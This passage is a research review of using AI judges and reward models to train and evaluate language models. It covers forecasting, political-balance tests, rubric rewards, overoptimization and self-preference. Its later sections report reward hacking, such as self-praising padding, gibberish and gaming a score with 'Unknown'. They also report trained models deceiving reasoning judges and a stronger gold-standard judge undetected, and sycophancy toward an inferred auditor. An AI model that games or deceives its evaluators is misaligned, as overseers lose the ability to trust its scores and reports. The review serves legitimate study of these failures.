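The questions and scales differ between rows, so only the figures within each row are comparable. Turtel and colleagues' trained score combines seven forecasts per question, which accounts for part of the gain. Their model beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202 and was probably far larger. Mantic's model matched the best general models Mantic tested. But Turtel and colleagues' model and Ye and colleagues' model were still less accurate than the betting markets.

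Ye and colleagues also investigated what their model had learned. They gave the articles it found before training, and those it found after, to several models that could not search. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. It also scored better by 0.035 with no articles. More than half of its advantage when reading the same articles therefore came from better default probabilities, and the rest from better use of evidence.

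The training questions need careful preparation. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used AI models to turn about 250,000 news articles into about 50,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answers. Training on these questions made the model worse at forecasting.

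A strictly proper score rewards a model for being honest about its uncertainty, but gives it little reason to attempt a hard question. Chandak and colleagues had a model name an answer and state its confidence, then scored it with a version of the Brier score in which an answer given with zero confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. When this score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to 4%.

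### What a correct forecast leaves unchecked

Many political outcomes take too long to be useful for training. An analyst might claim that the Liberals' exit will weaken trust in parliament for a generation, and no developer can wait that long. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains models on live questions and rewards them as events resolve. It reports training a model for eight days and saving a new version each day, which works only for questions that resolve quickly.

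Using past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may have already read about them. Mantic and Ye et al. therefore trained their models on events that happened after the models' original training data ended. Moving to a newer model leaves fewer such events, because its original training data ends later.

Counterfactual claims can never be checked against events. If the analyst writes that the government would have survived had the prime minister accepted the pension plan, nothing that happens later will show whether that is true. A conditional forecast made beforehand is a partial substitute. The analyst could give one probability of survival if the cabinet accepts the plan and another if it refuses, but only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. Even a good record on such forecasts wouldn't prove that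 accepting the plan would have saved the government, since cabinets that accept a coalition partner's demands may have been more stable to begin with.

An analyst can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose one analyst expects an election because he thinks the Liberals want a quarrel, and another because he believes in a secret plot by the president. If both give the election an 80% chance and it happens, both score 0.04. Chandak and colleagues point out that bad reasoning often gets the right answer to yes-or-no questions, because a guess has about a 50% chance of being right. They preferred questions that ask for a name, where lucky guesses are rarer.

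A developer could also ask for several forecasts that would differ depending on which explanation is right. If the Liberals want a quarrel, they will probably reject a revised pension plan, whereas the explanation about the president gives no reason to expect that. A model that gets a series of such forecasts right is more likely to have the right explanation. Someone still has to judge what each explanation implies. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

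### Two tests of balance

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political balance in late 2025, and both used AI models as graders.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' health policy, and the other for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

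Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The conditions favoured some models, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include guidance on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect their absence.

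Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual verdicts and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. These figures are not corrected for agreement by chance. The six models averaged about 90% on the test, and two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed would agree on 82% by chance. Agreement of 92% would then give a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.56, which is respectable but much less impressive than 92% sounds.

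The graders disagreed partly about what even-handedness means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude and GPT-5 graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers, graded each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without good reason.

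The worst bias scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, respectively, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to the public show signs of political bias, but most replies to the public have nothing to do with politics.

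OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers written to its own standard, and even those did not score zero. It gives no figure for the grader's agreement with humans or with another company's model. GPT-5 thinking also graded its own answers, so an independent judge still needs to confirm the improvement in the newer models.

The analysis of the coalition crisis would lose marks on OpenAI's test for calling the Liberals irresponsible. Penalising such judgements is sensible for a chatbot that answers millions of people with different politics, but it is a poor rule for political analysis in general, where readers often want a writer to reach a verdict and defend it. On Anthropic's test, a model that wrote equally shallow essays for both sides could get full marks, because the grader looks for differences between the answers.

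### Who decides what is neutral?

Political pressure has made the definition of neutrality matter more. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Supporters of those policies would say the order is not neutral itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

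Critics have also questioned the companies' definitions. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, Edwards (2025) argues that OpenAI's evaluation does not match its talk of objectivity. He thinks the company's real aim is the one in his title, and two of the five faults, amplifying a user's slant and voicing opinions, do concern how the chatbot behaves towards its user more than whether its claims are true.

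Another approach is to ask the public. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) counts an answer as neutral if people on both sides of the issue approve of it about equally. GPT's answers averaged an approval score of 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side. The lean varied by issue, with Grok's answers favouring the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. Prompting could produce more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

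Judging by approval has the advantage that no company or government sets the standard, but it can penalise accuracy. If the Liberals' supporters refuse to believe the 6% poll, a truthful analysis will get less approval from them than from their opponents, and a model could even out the scores by omitting the poll.

### Political lean in reward models and AI judges

A judge with a political lean could reward slanted analysis without anyone intending it, and repeated training on its judgements might make the slant worse. In an early study of this risk, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

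They then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts and three sizes of model, and removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher.

One possible explanation is accuracy, since the left-leaning statement on climate change may fit the science better. But the truth-trained models also leaned clearly to the left on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and to the right on taxation. Style could be another cause, if false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share wording. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that learned only from short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on one of the four sets of facts but not the others, so most of the lean remains unexplained.

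*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched people with strong ideologies less well. Both this study and the earlier one tested UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, so the same reward models can look left-leaning on paired statements but closest to a fairly conservative region on surveys. Elle's method may explain some of this difference. It converted each model's scores into probabilities over the possible answers, and a model with weak preferences will resemble any group whose members disagree.

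Questionnaires can also mislead. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 language models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide. Their answers agreed more with left-wing members of parliament than with right-wing ones. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their votes did not show the same left-wing pattern. Two voted no on 83–94% of the proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates, which looks more like caution about change than left-wing bias.

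Models may also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put 587 survey questions to six models, sometimes with an opening line identifying the asker as "a progressive Democrat" or "a conservative Republican". It concludes that such audits partly measure sycophancy toward whoever the model infers is asking.

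These results weaken the argument in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that the large number of studies reporting a left-wing bias shows that it exists. Studies that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong.

AI judges can agree with each other in the same way. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen from different companies and with different leanings, which agreed closely (κ = 0.84–0.91). On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a clearly left-leaning response an average of 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62, and a balanced one 15.5. Either the judges share a lean that puts the centre in the wrong place, or the "balanced" response was itself slightly left of centre, and adding more judges of the same kind would not show which.

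A developer could separate bias from accuracy by testing the judge on true statements that are awkward for one side or the other. For example, human activity is warming the planet, and nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity. An accurate judge should reward both statements over their denials, while a left-leaning judge might do so more reliably for the first. This method works only for questions of fact.

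Changing the names is a better test for analysis that includes explanations and verdicts. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge answers from other companies' models. The study also repeated the scoring with a judge from another company, hid the countries' names and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. Both judges ranked the models consistently, hiding the names made little difference, and the verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of the annotators.

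A developer could test a judge of political analysis by replacing "Liberals" with "Conservatives" in an analysis of the coalition crisis and changing nothing else. If the parties were real, their different records might justify a different mark. Parties in an invented country have no such records, so if the mark changes consistently over many such texts, the judge is reacting to the party's name.

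## What happens when an AI judge's scores become the training reward?

Swapping party names tests a judge on texts that already exist. In training, the judge's scores also affect what the model writes next, so a mistake that would produce one wrong verdict in a test can teach the model a habit.

The simplest way to turn verdicts into a reward is to have an AI judge score each answer from 1 to 10 and rescale the score to between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then works as it does for arithmetic problems, except that the judge's score replaces the check against an answer key. But a judge asked only for an overall score has to decide what matters in each answer, and it may apply different criteria each time, so many developers give it a rubric.

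### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Working from a reference answer, the models listed 7 to 20 criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

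reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Here is how the formula would treat two drafts of the essay on the lost election, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the election result correctly | Essential | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains where the lost votes went | Important | 0.7 | not met | met |
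| Compares the result with an earlier election | Optional | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids blaming turnout without evidence | Pitfall | 0.9 | met | met |

Both drafts score 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, even though Draft B gets the result wrong. In a weighted sum, doing well on less important criteria can make up for failing an essential one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each method and with direct marks given without a rubric. The looser method did best. In relative terms, it beat direct marking by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

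The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because those questions have an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o mini scores highly. Both test sets cover medical or scientific questions, where a good answer depends heavily on facts that a rubric can list. The quality of an essay or a story depends much less on such facts.

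Gunjal and colleagues showed where the gain came from in a follow-up experiment, in which they trained a model on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations from the same benchmark.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct mark | 23.9 |
| Mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
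| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and using both added twelve. A generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question. An essay question has no reference answer, so developers would need some other source of expertise, such as essays by experts.

A stricter formula can stop minor merits from making up for a serious failure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so Draft B would get zero. They also send each criterion to the most reliable checker available. For example, to check an answer about the time on a photographed clock, a language model copies the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model never sees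 the correct time, because it might copy that instead. An AI judge handles only the criteria that no program can check.

Yu and colleagues trained a model on three sets of questions about images. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when they rewarded only the final answer. The same division of labour would suit the election essay.

### Rewarding the better draft

A developer can also reward a draft for beating other drafts instead of for earning a high mark. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a judge that reads two responses to a writing request, sets out what matters for that request, criticises both responses and scores them against each other. During training, the writing model produces a group of drafts for each request, and the program picks one at random as the reference. A draft that beats the reference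 gets +1, and any other draft gets −1. If the reference is so good or so bad that nearly all the drafts get the same reward, the program skips that request.

Jia and colleagues chose a new reference each time because the model improves so quickly that a draft from an earlier round would soon be too easy to beat. They compared this method with ordinary training, which uses a reward model that scores each draft. Both runs started from Qwen3-32B-Base and used mostly Chinese requests.

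| Training in the experiment by Jia and colleagues | Company's own writing test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Reward model that scores each draft | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Comparison with another draft | 3.84 | 8.29 |

On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the model trained on scores looks better than the model trained on comparisons. But Jia and colleagues saw its answers decline into largely unreadable gibberish. They were also about 45% longer, and needless explanations of their own merits filled 22% of them, compared with 4% for the other model. The problem did show up in the company's own test, which uses a separate reward model fitted to human preferences on the same requests.

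The reward model that led to this was the more accurate judge on fixed tests. It picked the preferred text in 64.7% of pairs of creative and cultural writing and 62.8% of pairs of everyday writing. The comparing judge's scores were 57.5% and 54.8%, not far above chance. Jia and colleagues had trained the comparing judge on far fewer examples and had to stop early because training became too slow.

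Human raters confirmed part of this result. Jia and colleagues also applied the comparison method to a model that could already write well, and had people compare the results on 166 requests. The raters thought the trained model was better than its starting point 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times. They thought it was better than a version trained on scores 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two methods also differed in the judge, its training data and the formula for updating the model, so any advantage may not come from comparison itself.

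*Tournament Style RL* keeps the reference answers fixed. Before training, developers collect a small set of answers that range from poor to excellent and rank them. The judge then compares each new draft with every reference answer, and the reward is the share of comparisons the draft wins, so a draft that beats six of eight gets 0.75. With eight references, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only an eighth, whereas in Writing-Zero it can turn +1 into −1. The method beat existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its answers in blind comparisons.

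A range of references also reduces the problem that worried Jia and colleagues, since a model that already beats the weak answers still has to beat the strong ones. But once it beats them all, every draft scores 1, so training can no longer favor the better drafts.

### Why an accurate judge can be a poor reward

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

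score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias covers anything the judge consistently overrates, such as length or flattery. Reward hacking happens when the bias part of the score rises while true quality stays level or falls.

A fixed test can easily miss a serious bias. Suppose a judge marks 99% of a model's drafts correctly but gives top marks to the other 1%, which are worthless. This judge would look excellent on a test made up of such drafts. But if a developer has it choose the best of 100 drafts, it has a 63% chance of choosing a worthless one, because that is the chance that the batch contains at least one. With 500 drafts, the chance is 99%.

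Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it also makes the winning kind of draft more common in the next round. A kind that made up 1% of drafts at the start may make up half by the end. As Yu and colleagues put it, a judge's errors only add noise when it scores a fixed set of answers, but in training any systematic error becomes an incentive.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality would have required an enormous number of human verdicts, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called it the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score while tracking the gold-standard model's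 score.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the score from the small model kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. For best-of-N, the KL divergence equals log N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

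To see what this means in practice, take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Number of drafts (N) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the best of 60,000 drafts gives about the same quality as choosing the best of four. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions with 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

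Random error cannot explain the fall in quality. If a judge's random errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of any rise in its score reflects better quality, and the rest is luck. In the simple model that Gao and colleagues analyse, quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must be different at the extremes. For example, they might be largest on unusual answers that were absent from its training data.

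Larger reward models and more data both gave higher gold scores, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, but in their experiments it worked no better than stopping training early.

A later study puts a number on the value of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

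√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The formula fitted their experiments closely. It implies that moving further from the original model stops helping once K reaches about log M, and may then do harm. It also makes progress expensive. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the best possible gain by only 41%.

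In both studies a reward model stood in for people, so they show how a small judge's scores diverge from a larger judge's. Developers can watch for the same divergence during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses two judges to grade the same answers every 20 training steps, the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger model from a different family. If the reward judge were always too generous by the same amount, that would not make the gap between their scores grow. If the reward judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, the model has probably learned to raise the reward judge's score without improving its answers.

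### When the stronger judge is fooled too

This check fails if the model learns to fool both judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to do this. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as their gold standard, and it marked about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate these marks. Some of these judges gave a mark immediately. Others reasoned first, and had also learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, with the judges' marks as the reward.

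Most of the models trained with judges that did not reason eventually got the top mark of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then collapsing. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

With judges that reasoned, the gold scores kept rising too, slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the models were getting high marks by deceiving the judges, not by answering well, so the rising scores did not show that reasoning had solved the problem.

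The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. One of the models, based on Meta's small Llama 3.1, was tested on a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 and well ahead of Gemini 2.5. A version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs won 90.8%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times, but could not get it to detect the deception. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b were both much stronger than the model that fooled them, though they date from 2025 and newer judges may be harder to fool.

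The judges' accuracy on a fixed test would not have predicted any of this.

| Judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues | Agreement with the gold standard (%) | What happened to the gold score in training |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion parameters | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deception |
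| Reasoning, 8 billion parameters | 89.3 | Kept rising, through deception |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, without imitating the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Never reached a high level |

The last row suggests an explanation. The reasoning judges may have learned to reason more like the gold standard, and so probably shared more of its blind spots. A model that learned to exploit those blind spots could then fool the gold standard as well. When a judge has different blind spots, the model learns tricks that the gold standard can detect.

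Another experiment, on fiction, seems at first to contradict this one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold-standard judge on the Reddit story votes in LitBench. It matched 79% of the votes on new pairs. On a fixed test, smaller judges that reasoned agreed with the gold standard more often than those that did not. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold standard gave higher ratings to the writers trained by judges that did not reason.

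The two results conflict less than they appear to, because this gold standard gave verdicts without reasons, so the reasoning judges had no reasoning to imitate. The judges in the last row of the table also had none, and they also did badly. In both studies, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor way to choose a judge for training. Raychev and colleagues found that an earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

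"Better" here means rated higher by one learned judge of Reddit stories. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of writer, the writers trained without reasoning won 42, nearly an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a writer began with the same line. As with the image generators that gave everyone the same face, a judge that sees only one or two outputs at a time cannot detect this repetition.

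### Gains that human readers confirmed

AI judges can also teach a model to write stories that people prefer. For *POLARIS* (2026), Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 writing prompts reverse-engineered from published short stories. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored the model's stories using a rubric, with up to 100 points for qualities such as character and narrative arc and up to 151 points off for faults such as cliché and contradiction.

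To calculate the reward, a program adjusted the judge's score. It took off points for repetition and for missing the requested length, and it gave no credit for severely malformed text. Rajendhran and colleagues added some of these defences after seeing how models exploited the rubric. Very short stories scored too well because they had fewer sentences for the judge to fault, so the program scaled their reward down. Training models towards the rubric's good qualities also led to purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language to the rubric.

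Rajendhran and colleagues also added a published human story to each group of five stories the model wrote for a prompt, and the judge scored all six. The published story's advantage follows the usual group formula, except that the average and standard deviation come from only the model's five scores. They then multiplied this advantage by a weight that rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the model's scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the published story scores 0.7, its advantage is (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 3, which becomes 1.2 once the weight reaches 0.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the published story, even when its five attempts are about equally good.

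Two readers rated pieces written for 60 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred the trained model to the original 67.5% of the time, with a plausible range of 55% to 80%. Against a model three times its size, the trained model won 51.2% of the time, which is effectively a tie. The readers praised its voice and its attention to the prompt, but they also found heavy, jargon-filled language and details that contradicted each other. This is good evidence that the model improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only two readers and their agreement was modest (κ = 0.36).

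Other projects also had people compare the models' outputs. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert readers preferred the trained model's answers in 50.7% of comparisons and the original's in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. Four AI judges, deciding by majority, preferred the trained model's answers in 63.3% and the original's in 13.3%. Both groups favored the trained model, but the people called more ties. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators preferred the trained model's writing 70.5% of the time.

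### What separates the successes from the failures

The most obvious difference between POLARIS and the models that deceived their judges is the amount of training. POLARIS wrote about 6,400 stories over 160 training steps. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment had each written more than 700,000 answers before their gold scores began to climb quickly. A model with so many attempts is far more likely to find something its judge badly overrates. This fits the curves Gao and colleagues measured, which show real improvement early in training.

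The rewards also differed. POLARIS had programmed penalties that persuasive writing could not avoid, and its human stories pulled it towards text that people had chosen to publish. But most of the gain did not depend on the human stories. When GPT-5.4 marked the models on the same rubric, the original scored 18.5, a version trained without human stories scored 49.7, and POLARIS scored 52.1. The stories helped more on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, where the version trained without them scored 37.7 and POLARIS scored 44.1.

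A strong judge doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since a much weaker model fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Looking for tricks and warning the judge about them isn't enough either. Liu and colleagues did this before their main experiment, and the models still fooled the judge.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The best test would be to train POLARIS for much longer and have people read its stories at regular intervals. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, and Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that more training would increase the benefit of the human stories. Scores were also rising in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the reason was clear only from reading the answers.

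## Do AI judges favour their own writing?

The judges in those experiments mostly marked other models' work. Developers also have a model judge its own writing, either for convenience or so that it can improve without outside help. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of political balance, each company's grader marked its own answers along with those of other models. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

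A judge can prefer its own work without being biased, because the work may be better. This seems to have been true of GPT-6 Astra's pictures in the pixel art study.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Both models answered the same 500 everyday requests, and each then judged every pair of answers. A panel of three other models supplied a reference verdict on each pair.

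| Judge | Qwen's win rate (%) | Llama's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Llama | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Panel | 54.5 | 45.5 |

If the panel is right, Llama gave itself 4.5 points too many and Qwen gave itself 2.2 points too few, even though Qwen preferred its own answers and Llama split the wins evenly. Gaps this small could be luck, but a judge's win rate for itself is still weak evidence of bias without separate evidence of quality.

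### Tasks with a known answer

Tasks with checkable answers provide that evidence without a panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each model then compared its answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote each one. It judged every pair twice, once in each order.

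Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs of mathematics answers in which one answer was its own and exactly one was correct. When it chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

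Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. Then 96 of those 99 choices (97%) are justified, but the model has failed in three of the four pairs where it should have chosen the other answer.

Chen, Wei and colleagues call this failure harmful self-preference. They found that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are generally more prone to this failure when they do make one, which means they are less likely to detect their own mistakes.

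### Favouritism or an ordinary mistake?

A model that gets a question wrong may rate the wrong answer above the right one, whoever wrote it. In the same way, a pupil who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will mark 54 as correct on anyone's paper.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by rerunning four earlier studies, including the two above, with an extra comparison. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a rival's, and found answers by other models that had lost to the same rival. They then calculated

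self-preference = P(votes for its own losing answer) − P(votes for another model's losing answer)

In 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also occurred when the losing answer came from another model, leaving only about 10% specific to the judge's own text. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance once this was accounted for, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own text.

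More of the effect remained on tasks that need judgement. About 1% remained in mathematics and 11% in programming, compared with 17% in translation, 21% for everyday requests and 32% on a test of truthfulness.

Some of this remainder may be fair judgement, because two answers that lose to the same rival can differ in quality. On questions with a known answer, Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they kept only pairs of responses that gave the same wrong answer. Responses to everyday requests can't be matched so strictly.

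The distinction between bias and poor judgement matters less for a developer who wants to train on the verdicts. A judge that picks a bad answer because it can't distinguish it from a good one rewards that answer just as much as a biased judge would.

### Are better models fairer judges?

Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, which seems to contradict the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the gap was 2.1 points.

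Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same everyday requests, and their figures explain most of the conflict.

| Qwen2.5 model (parameters) | Chance of voting for its own losing answer (%) | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | +9.2 |
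| 32 billion | 22.3 | +11.9 |

The smallest model was guessing. It voted for its own losing answers about half the time, and for other models' losing answers at about the same rate. Its answers were usually worse than its rival's, so random votes would have given it far more wins than its answers merited. Larger models voted for their own losing answers less often, but a larger share of those votes was specific to their own text, reaching about half for the largest model in the table.

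Larger models therefore had less total error, but the part of it that looks like real self-preference was larger. All of these models are from 2024, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, most of them newer. Each model answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often the model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline of how often it chose the same answer both times when neither was its own.

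The Chinese company Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, so it favoured other models' answers. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral.

The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship with its bias, and neither did its skill as a judge. Of the thirteen models that could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, six noticeably favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral.

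The baseline can't fully cancel out general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues intended it to. Each answer in a baseline pair serves as the target in turn, so a judge that favours long answers can have the same baseline as one that favours short answers. If the judge that favours long answers also writes them, its preference for length will still look like self-preference.

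The results also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini to judge whether two answers are equally good. On a set of deliberately close pairs, three human experts' verdict matched the AI verdict 80% of the time. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate something about Claude's answers, Claude may have been right to mark its own answers down.

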